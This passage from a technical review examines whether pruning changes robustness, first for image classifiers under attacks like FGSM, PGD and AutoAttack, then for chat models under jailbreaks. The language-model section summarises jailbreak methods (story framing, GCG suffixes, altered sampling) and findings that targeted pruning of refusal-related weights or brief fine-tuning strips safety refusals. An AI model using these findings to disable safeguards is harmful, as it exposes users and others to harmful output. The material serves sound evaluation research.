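Guo's $L_2$ tests can support the claim that pruning moved the decision boundary further from the images. PGD would probably have added little to Carlini–Wagner in those tests. DeepFool is weaker than Carlini–Wagner, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) explains. Each DeepFool step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards the original image, so it often travels further than necessary and overestimates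 the distance to the boundary.

The $L_2$ results are weak evidence about $L_\infty$ robustness. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by $e$ gives an $L_2$ length of $\sqrt{784}\,e = 28e$. If the smallest change that alters a network's prediction has an $L_2$ length of 1.4, the smallest such change in $L_\infty$ must be at least 0.05, but it could be several times that. Pruning can also increase one distance while reducing the other, as it did in the four-weight classifier.

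For $L_\infty$, both teams' results give only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. In Jordao and Pedrini's results, the limits at 8/255 are 21.60% for the dense ResNet56 and 25.28% after filter pruning. Although the second limit is higher, the pruned network's true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the dense network's. In their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues make a similar criticism of a structured pruning study, apparently Jordao and Pedrini's, calling its single-step FGSM test potentially unreliable.

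The same objection applies to the FGSM results from Luyu Wang's group, which suggest that pruning reduces robustness. The lack of PGD tests in the studies that found a benefit therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

### One step on a curved loss

Because FGSM computes the gradient only once, it can overshoot when the loss curves. Suppose that shifting one input by $\delta$ changes the loss by

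$$\Delta L(\delta) = \delta - 10\delta^2$$

and that the network makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 0.02. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves to $\delta = 0.1$. There the change in loss is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.01 recomputes the slope as it goes. At $\delta = 0.03$ the loss has risen by 0.021, which is enough to fool the network.

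With a budget of 0.03, FGSM would have succeeded too. Larger budgets make this kind of failure more likely, a particular concern for Guo's $L_\infty$ tests at 0.1. If pruning and retraining make the loss more curved, accuracy under FGSM can rise even though adversarial examples are just as close as before, while FGSM can exaggerate the harm from pruning and retraining if they make the loss less curved.

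### Large logits and vanishing gradients

An iterative attack can also fail. A network's logits are its class scores before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. FGSM and ordinary PGD usually increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

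$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

The four-weight classifier has weights $(3, 1, 1, 1)$, so its weighted sum for the input $(1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ is 3.6. If the gap between the two classes' logits is set equal to this sum, $s$, the cross-entropy gradient is the weight vector multiplied by $-1/(1+e^{s})$. Multiplying all the weights by 100 doesn't change the prediction for any input. The table compares the original and scaled classifiers under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.7.

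| | Original weights | Weights × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.6 | 360 |
| $L_\infty$ distance to the boundary | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Size of $1/(1+e^{s})$ | 0.027 | about $10^{-156}$ |
| Same value in single precision | 0.027 | 0 |
| FGSM, or PGD from the original input | Succeeds | Fails |
| Same step, using the gradient of the logit gap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The smallest positive number in standard single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the second gradient as exactly zero. FGSM then has no direction to follow and returns the input unchanged. PGD does the same at every step, unless a random start lands close to the boundary. An attack that reduces the logit gap itself still works, because the gradient of the gap is the weight vector, which is now 100 times longer.

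A tiny but nonzero gradient does little harm to FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. With more than two classes, however, FGSM can have problems before the whole gradient reaches zero. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, single precision can round $p_y$ to exactly 1. This removes the first term of the gradient but leaves the others, so the attack raises the other logits without lowering the correct one.

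Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under a PGD variant that uses cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Almost every entry in the network's gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. Another network had 89.48% accuracy under the same cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under one based on differences between logits.

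A more relevant example is the pruned CIFAR-10 network whose last layer Siyue Wang's group rescaled. FGSM became much less successful, but the success rate of Carlini–Wagner, which uses logits, fell only from 85.0% to 83.9%. Targeted FGSM's success rate was also nearly unchanged, at 11.2% before and 11.1% after, and the attack still changed the images by nearly the full budget. A targeted attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class. That probability is far from 1 when the network is confident in the correct answer, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

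The results on the rescaled network also cast doubt on the benefit the group reported for pruning alone. Targeted BIM succeeded on 25.3% of images against the pruned network and 43.4% against the rescaled one. Rescaling hardly changes predictions, so the adversarial images that fooled the rescaled network should also fool the pruned one, which means BIM missed many of the pruned network's adversarial examples. Counting them reduces pruning's apparent advantage over the dense network from 38 points to about 20, without counting any that BIM missed on the dense network.

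### Could clean retraining have the same effect?

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by making the logits larger. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) warns that gradients may vanish if the weights keep growing. It also shows that accuracy under PGD changes noticeably when the logits are rescaled by factors from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{3}$.

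A pruned and retrained network has usually had more clean training than its dense parent. The extra training might enlarge its logits and so improve its score under FGSM or PGD without making it any harder to fool. This is a hypothesis, since the main pruning studies do not report logits before and after retraining. Deleting weights, however, tends to shrink the logits, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, limits how far they can grow back.

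Large logits can't easily explain Guo's $L_2$ gains. DeepFool estimates the distance to a rival class as

$$\frac{|z_i - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\|_2}$$

and multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Carlini–Wagner also uses logits, and its search over the constant $c$ can compensate for their scale.

Zero gradients are a greater concern for Jordao and Pedrini's results, because FGSM was their only gradient attack. If the filter-pruned ResNet56 had zero gradients on a few hundred more of the 10,000 test images than the dense network, that would be enough to produce its whole gain of 3.68 points. Their transfer tests provide a rough check, since an image that FGSM leaves unchanged is harmless to other networks too. Images made on the pruned ResNet56 were 1.1 and 0.4 points less effective against the two MobileNetV2 networks than images made on the dense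 one. Larger logits in the pruned network would have this effect, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Counting the zero gradients, or repeating FGSM with the logits divided by 10 and by 100, would be a much better test.

### Why PGD at the usual budget would not settle it

Adding PGD at 8/255 may not fix the positive studies, because it usually leaves almost nothing to compare when the networks are naturally trained. Under PGD, for example, Luyu Wang's dense CIFAR-10 network correctly classified only about 50 more images in 10,000 than its pruned versions did. Even if that difference is real, it concerns only the few images that were hardest to attack.

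Croce and Hein's results for three versions of JEM, a classifier with a random component, show how a large perturbation budget shrinks differences in accuracy. At 4/255, the three versions had accuracies of 42.55%, 45.49% and 47.97%. At 8/255, they had 6.36%, 8.15% and 9.92%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 5.4 points to 3.6. With a still larger budget, all three accuracies would approach zero.

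A score of zero means that an attacker with that budget can fool the network on every image, which is useful to know when deciding whether to rely on pruning for protection. It can't show whether pruning moved the decision boundary slightly closer or further away. Merkle and colleagues could measure such shifts because their PGD budgets were no larger than 1/255.

### Measuring robustness at every budget

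A minimum-norm attack can cover all budgets in one run. Let $d_i$ be the smallest change that fools the network on image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the network already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget is then

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon]$$

which is the share of the $n$ images whose smallest change exceeds the budget. Suppose that for five images the distances, in units of 1/255, are 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for a dense network, and 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5 after pruning.

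| Budget (× 1/255) | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.75 | 40% | 60% |
| 2.75 | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

A study could report a benefit, harm or no effect, depending on which row it tested. The average distance rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so a study that gave only the average would report a benefit. This average is the area under the curve of $R(\epsilon)$. Guo's average DeepFool distance is such an area, since it counts misclassified images as zero. Guo's group could have drawn the full curves from the distances they had already computed.

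The curve is only as accurate as the attack used to produce it. Croce and Hein designed the minimum-norm attack FAB to correct DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. At each step, FAB approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface and finds two points on it, one nearest the current image and one nearest the original. It then moves to a combination of these points, which keeps it closer to the original. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the result.

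### AutoAttack and checks on convergence

AutoAttack combines FAB with three other attacks. Two are versions of APGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and it then restarts from the best point found. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio,

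$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the ratio doesn't change. The fourth attack, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds.

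Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and more than 30 in eight. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was only 3 points. One of the networks with a larger drop shows why it matters to combine different kinds of attack. The two APGD versions reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34% and FAB didn't fool it at all, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. When a gradient-free attack beats gradient attacks that have full access to the weights, it is a strong sign of gradient masking.

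AutoAttack doesn't remove the floor effect. It would push the accuracy of naturally trained networks even closer to zero at 8/255, so comparisons of dense and pruned networks should use smaller perturbation budgets. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum test for a new defence, not a final one.

Adding more steps to PGD is not always a reliable check. Croce and Hein found that, with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often below what APGD can reach. Evaluators should therefore vary the step size too. They should also check that accuracy never rises as the budget grows. It did rise under BIM on Siyue Wang's pruned network.

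Adding or removing a scaling factor on the logits is another check that takes little compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied a network's logits by 10 during the attack, which strengthened the gradients and showed that the network's robustness under ordinary PGD was only apparent. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by random factors to defend against attacks that use only a network's outputs, because the fluctuations disrupt the attacker's search. A researcher who has the network can remove these factors before testing.

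### Pruned networks retested with AutoAttack

*Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) retested three methods that combine pruning with adversarial training: ATMC from Gui's group, HYDRA, and a method by Ye and colleagues that uses an optimization technique called ADMM. It used an extended version of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for networks with 90% or 95% of their weights pruned.

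| Method and network | Reported, 90% | Reported, 95% | AutoAttack, 90% | AutoAttack, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.78 | 43.24 | 38.20 | 36.30 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.83 | 42.75 | 36.90 | 35.70 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.37 | 44.17 | 44.07 | 43.00 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.56 | 43.96 | 40.50 | 38.20 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20 | 54.20 | 52.80 | 50.90 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.50 | 48.70 | 46.70 | 45.10 |

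Eleven of the twelve networks were less robust than reported, and the average drop across all twelve was 3.8 points. The overstatement was greater at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six pairs. In three pairs, the more heavily pruned network was slightly more robust according to the reported figures but less robust under AutoAttack. These differences are only one or two points, and with 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although testing every network on the same images makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. Still, the results show how a weaker test could hide a loss of robustness from pruning.

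Piras and colleagues also measured how far each clean image lay from the dense network's decision boundary. They compared images that only the dense network classified correctly with images that both the dense and pruned networks classified correctly. When one image was drawn at random from each group, the one that the pruned network misclassified was closer to the boundary 89% to 96% of the time. If naturally trained networks behave similarly, light pruning should mostly affect images near the boundary, where only attacks with small budgets can reveal the change.

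For their 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues pruned networks with 11 available methods and ran AutoAttack on the full test sets at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, where they could compare their results with published PGD figures, the latter were 1.70 to 6.37 points higher. Some of that difference may come from retraining the networks or from slightly different sparsities rather than from the attack.

The benchmark also includes the dense parents for five of the methods that prune individual weights. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 pruned by 90% with HYDRA was the only one of the 30 pruned networks that was more robust than its parent, by about one point. The results on SVHN were more mixed. A ResNet18 pruned by 90% with HARP had 45.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.08% for its parent.

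The perturbation budget also affected how the methods ranked. In the benchmark's curves, which come from a minimum-norm attack tuned separately for each network, HARP ranked first at small budgets, FlyingBird usually did around 8/255, and HYDRA did at larger budgets. Of the 26 methods in the survey, only HYDRA had originally been tested at several budgets.

All the retested networks had adversarial training, so these results don't measure what pruning does without it. The survey lists one method, SR-GKP from Zhong's group, that uses only natural training before and after pruning. It is one of three methods whose original PGD tests used fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues tried to include it in the benchmark but could not fix its code or adapt it to their networks.

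### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Research on adversarially trained pruned networks now has a fairly settled evaluation standard. *S2AP*, from 2025, uses AutoAttack at 8/255 for all its robustness results and reports standard deviations, which reach 1.41 points for its ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. At 90% sparsity, adding its method to HYDRA raised robust accuracy from 46.76% to 47.27%, with standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.09. If naturally trained networks vary as much, a half-point gain in a single network, like some of Jordao and Pedrini's, is very weak evidence.

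Evaluations of naturally trained networks are less uniform. Barsbey and colleagues used small budgets and ran AutoAttack on one architecture, whereas *Domain-Aware Pruning* used FGSM and PGD. Outside pruning research, *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) measured how much robustness networks lose when defences make their training images harder to reconstruct. The networks lost between 0.31 and 5.4 points of robust accuracy for each percentage point of protection, depending on the size of the adversarial change.

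## Pruning language models without retraining

Most of the image studies retrained their networks after pruning, but developers often prune large language models without retraining them, because retraining billions of parameters is expensive. Comparing such a model with the unpruned original shows the effect of removing weights, separate from any effect of retraining.

Many of these studies use Wanda, a method introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Wanda runs a small sample of text through the model and gives each weight the score

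$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the sample. For each output, it deletes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the others unchanged. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight first, but Wanda would delete the 0.5 weight first.

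Robustness here mostly means that a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safety training. An attacker may wrap the request in a misleading story, add a string of characters found by an automated search, or change how the model samples its words. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

### A gain from light pruning

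Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that light pruning made some chat models harder to jailbreak. They used Wanda to prune the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, without retraining. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Those layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so the 20% setting removed about 6% of its weights overall.

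The researchers tested the models on 2,250 prompts, made by putting 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. Pruning raised Llama-2's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. Its resistance peaked with 20% of the attention weights removed, and at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly changed. Guo's and Merkle's groups had found that the robustness of image classifiers also rose and then fell with pruning, though at much higher sparsity.

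A second language model graded the responses and counted any attempt at the task as a successful attack, even a useless one, so the gain can't come from pruned models giving worse answers. But the 2,250 prompts were built from ten templates, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. If Llama-2 had gone from never refusing one template to always refusing it, its average refusal rate would have risen by ten points.

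Hasan and colleagues ran two further tests on Llama-2, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. In one, they reused their jailbreak templates. In the other, they used GCG, an automated search guided by the model's gradients, to find an adversarial suffix for each of ten requests.

| Attention weights removed | Refusals out of 5,720 prompts | Successful GCG attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
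| None | 5,699 | 4 |
| 10% | 5,704 | 5 |
| 20% | 5,706 | 4 |
| 30% | 5,695 | 0 |
| 40% | Not reported | 4 |

The dense model already refused 99.6% of the template prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. Under GCG, pruning helped only at 30%, the level at which it did harm under the fixed templates. The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for that result and suggest that stronger attacks require more pruning. However, Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09, even before correcting for the testing of four pruned models. The number of successful attacks also returned to four at 40%, so chance is a likely explanation.

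They attribute the improvement to regularization, meaning that pruning makes a model fit the peculiarities of its training data less closely. In the pruned Llama-2, words in the harmful task attended more to each other and less to the surrounding template. This measure peaked at 20% pruning, as did the refusal rate. Relative to the harmful tasks alone, the templates were also less predictable to the pruned model than to the dense one. The experiments show that these changes accompany the extra refusals, but not that they cause them.

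The researchers also pruned 30% of the weights of linear regression models with correlated inputs. Test error fell in 11 of 12 settings, but often only slightly, for example from 262.35 to 262.27. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results only weakly support a claim about deliberate attacks.

### Refusal as a trained behaviour

Of the three models, only Llama-2 Chat had safety training based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, and it gained the most from pruning. Vicuna also improved despite lacking this training, so the pattern isn't exact, but the results suggest that pruning can strengthen refusal only if a model has already learned to refuse.

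The analogy with image classifiers is weakest here. Developers teach a chat model to refuse some requests, so it has robustness that pruning could remove. In that respect it is more like an adversarially trained classifier than an ordinary one. Refusal is also partly separate from the ability to answer. A chat model under attack has to decline a task it may be able to do, whereas a classifier has to do its usual task correctly.

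In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed that pruning can make a model comply with harmful requests while preserving most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. They scored the weights of Llama-2 Chat separately for their importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then removed weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, even without a jailbreak. Average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before pruning. When jailbreaks were used, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to compromise the model.

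Compression may remove some of these weights even though it doesn't target them. If Wanda's sample text contains only ordinary instructions, a weight that matters mainly for refusal can receive a low score.

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights that mattered least for refusal, which made the model slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. Random pruning made it less safe, and removing just 10% of the weights this way reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks to below 50%. The benefit of light pruning therefore depends on which weights are removed. The researchers warn that their adversarial suffixes, found using the original model, may not transfer to the modified ones. Some of the gain against suffixes could therefore be false.

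Two studies pruned models to make them safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed weights associated with harmful answers, then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples. The pruned models gave less usable harmful information than unpruned models fine-tuned the same way. Like HYDRA for image classifiers, these methods choose weights with safety in mind, so their success doesn't show that ordinary compression has the same effect.

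### Removing half the weights

Compression usually removes far more than 6% of a model. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Llama-2 Chat (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3 Instruct (8 billion) without retraining. They ran Wanda with either ordinary instructions or harmful requests followed by refusals as sample text. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 AdvBench requests.

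| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial suffixes | Altered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | 16 | 9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with refusals | 17 | 13 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary text | 17 | 24 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 60 | 35 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3, dense | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with refusals | 1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary text | 4 | 13 | 12.0 |

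The plain requests and the altered-sampling test left out the models' usual chat formatting, which may be why even the dense Llama-2 failed to refuse some plain requests. With ordinary sample text, Wanda made both models easier to attack with suffixes. Sample text containing refusals prevented much of this added vulnerability, as we would expect if ordinary text leads Wanda to give low scores to weights needed for refusal. Those refusals came from the same collection as the test requests, so the protection might be smaller against other kinds of harmful requests.

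Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls refusal. Chhabra and Khalili found that this was still true after pruning, but the direction had changed. Its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.34 and 0.90 in the pruned models and at least 0.99 in models stored at lower precision. They attribute the loss of safety to this change.

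Their own figures don't fit that explanation well. In Llama-2, Wanda changed the direction more when the sample text contained refusals (a similarity of 0.35) than when it was ordinary text (0.54), yet the model with the larger change was at least as safe on every test. Llama-3 shows the same pattern. The evidence that the original direction matters is better. In the Llama-2 model pruned with ordinary text, strengthening that direction in one layer cut the success rate of suffixes by 41%. That works out to a rate of about 14%, still above the dense model's 9%.

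The largest increases in attack success may overstate the danger. Chhabra and Khalili counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense from a damaged model would count too. Magnitude pruning damaged Llama-2 more than Wanda did, and also had the highest attack success rates. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes pruned models whose answers looked like harmful instructions but contained only vague or irrelevant content.

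In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of behaviour. They removed two of every four consecutive weights from three 13-billion-parameter models and did not tune the models afterwards. The table shows the change in score after Wanda pruning, in points on a 100-point scale where higher is better.

| Test | Llama-2 Chat | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
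| General knowledge | −17.9 | −21.0 | −19.0 |
| Adversarially altered text | +2.4 | −1.8 | +16.5 |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | −16.4 | +6.6 | −23.0 |
| Avoiding toxic output | −31.7 | +3.4 | +12.4 |
| Ethics | −31.8 | −17.8 | +22.3 |

The test with altered text is the closest to the image experiments, because the model has to classify a changed input correctly. Two of the three models improved on this test, while their knowledge scores fell by nearly a fifth of the scale. However, the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses less often can score higher without being harder to fool. Hong and colleagues conclude that pruning significantly reduces trustworthiness even at 50% sparsity. Llama-2 Chat's results fit that conclusion fairly well, but Vicuna's are mixed.

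The damage from removing half the weights also depends heavily on the model. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (*UNICOMP*, 2026) used Wanda to prune Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by 50%. On average, Llama kept 40% of its score on reasoning tests and Qwen kept 79%. In a wider comparison of compression methods, they also measured jailbreak resistance and refusal of misuse, and found that good performance on ordinary tasks was not a reliable sign that a model had stayed safe.

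### Prompts fixed in advance

The next table applies the same two questions to these studies as to those of image classifiers.

| Study | Retrained version of the same pruned model? | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | No | Fixed templates, plus GCG on ten requests |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Suffixes computed in advance, altered sampling |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Fixed benchmark |
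| Chhabra and Khalili | No | Suffixes computed in advance, altered sampling |
| von Rad and colleagues | No, but they tested other pruned models with further training | Fixed benchmarks |
| Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* | Yes | Fixed requests without jailbreaks |

Only the small GCG test optimized prompts against the pruned models. Like transferred adversarial images, suffixes found on the dense model make the pruned model look more robust than it is. This weakens evidence that pruning improves robustness and strengthens evidence that pruning reduces it. Chhabra and Khalili likely computed their suffixes on the dense models. If so, suffixes optimized for the pruned models would probably have succeeded even more often.

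The altered-sampling attack avoids this problem because it draws new responses from the model under test. It also succeeded more often after Wanda pruning with ordinary text, by about 5 percentage points for Llama-2 and 7 for Llama-3.

### What retraining restores

Dhoka and colleagues compared unpruned, pruned and retrained versions of four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed whole blocks of layers, from 2 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B to 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of 100 unsafe requests, the unpruned models refused 66 to 97 and the pruned models refused 29 to 51. All four pruned models also lost almost all their ability to call functions and do mathematics, so the pruning had damaged them severely.

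They then retrained the pruned models on responses written by the unpruned ones. How often the retrained models refused requests depended on the training data. The unpruned Qwen had refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on an even mixture that included safety examples restored this excessive refusal of harmless requests. After retraining without safety examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

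Reported alone, the study's balanced score would have hidden that difference. It averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. The score is $(97 + 49)/2 = 73$ for the unpruned Qwen and $(50 + 94)/2 = 72$ for the model retrained without safety examples, although the second model refused about half as many unsafe requests. Hasan and colleagues checked that their pruned models could still do ordinary tasks, but those benchmarks don't show whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

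Retraining on harmless data can itself stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an unpruned Llama-2 Chat on 10 ordinary instruction examples, it failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, and with 100 examples it failed to refuse 94%. A chat model that is pruned and then retrained on ordinary text could therefore become unsafe even if pruning did no harm. As with image classifiers, separating the effects of pruning and retraining would require an unpruned model retrained the same way, which Dhoka and colleagues did not include.
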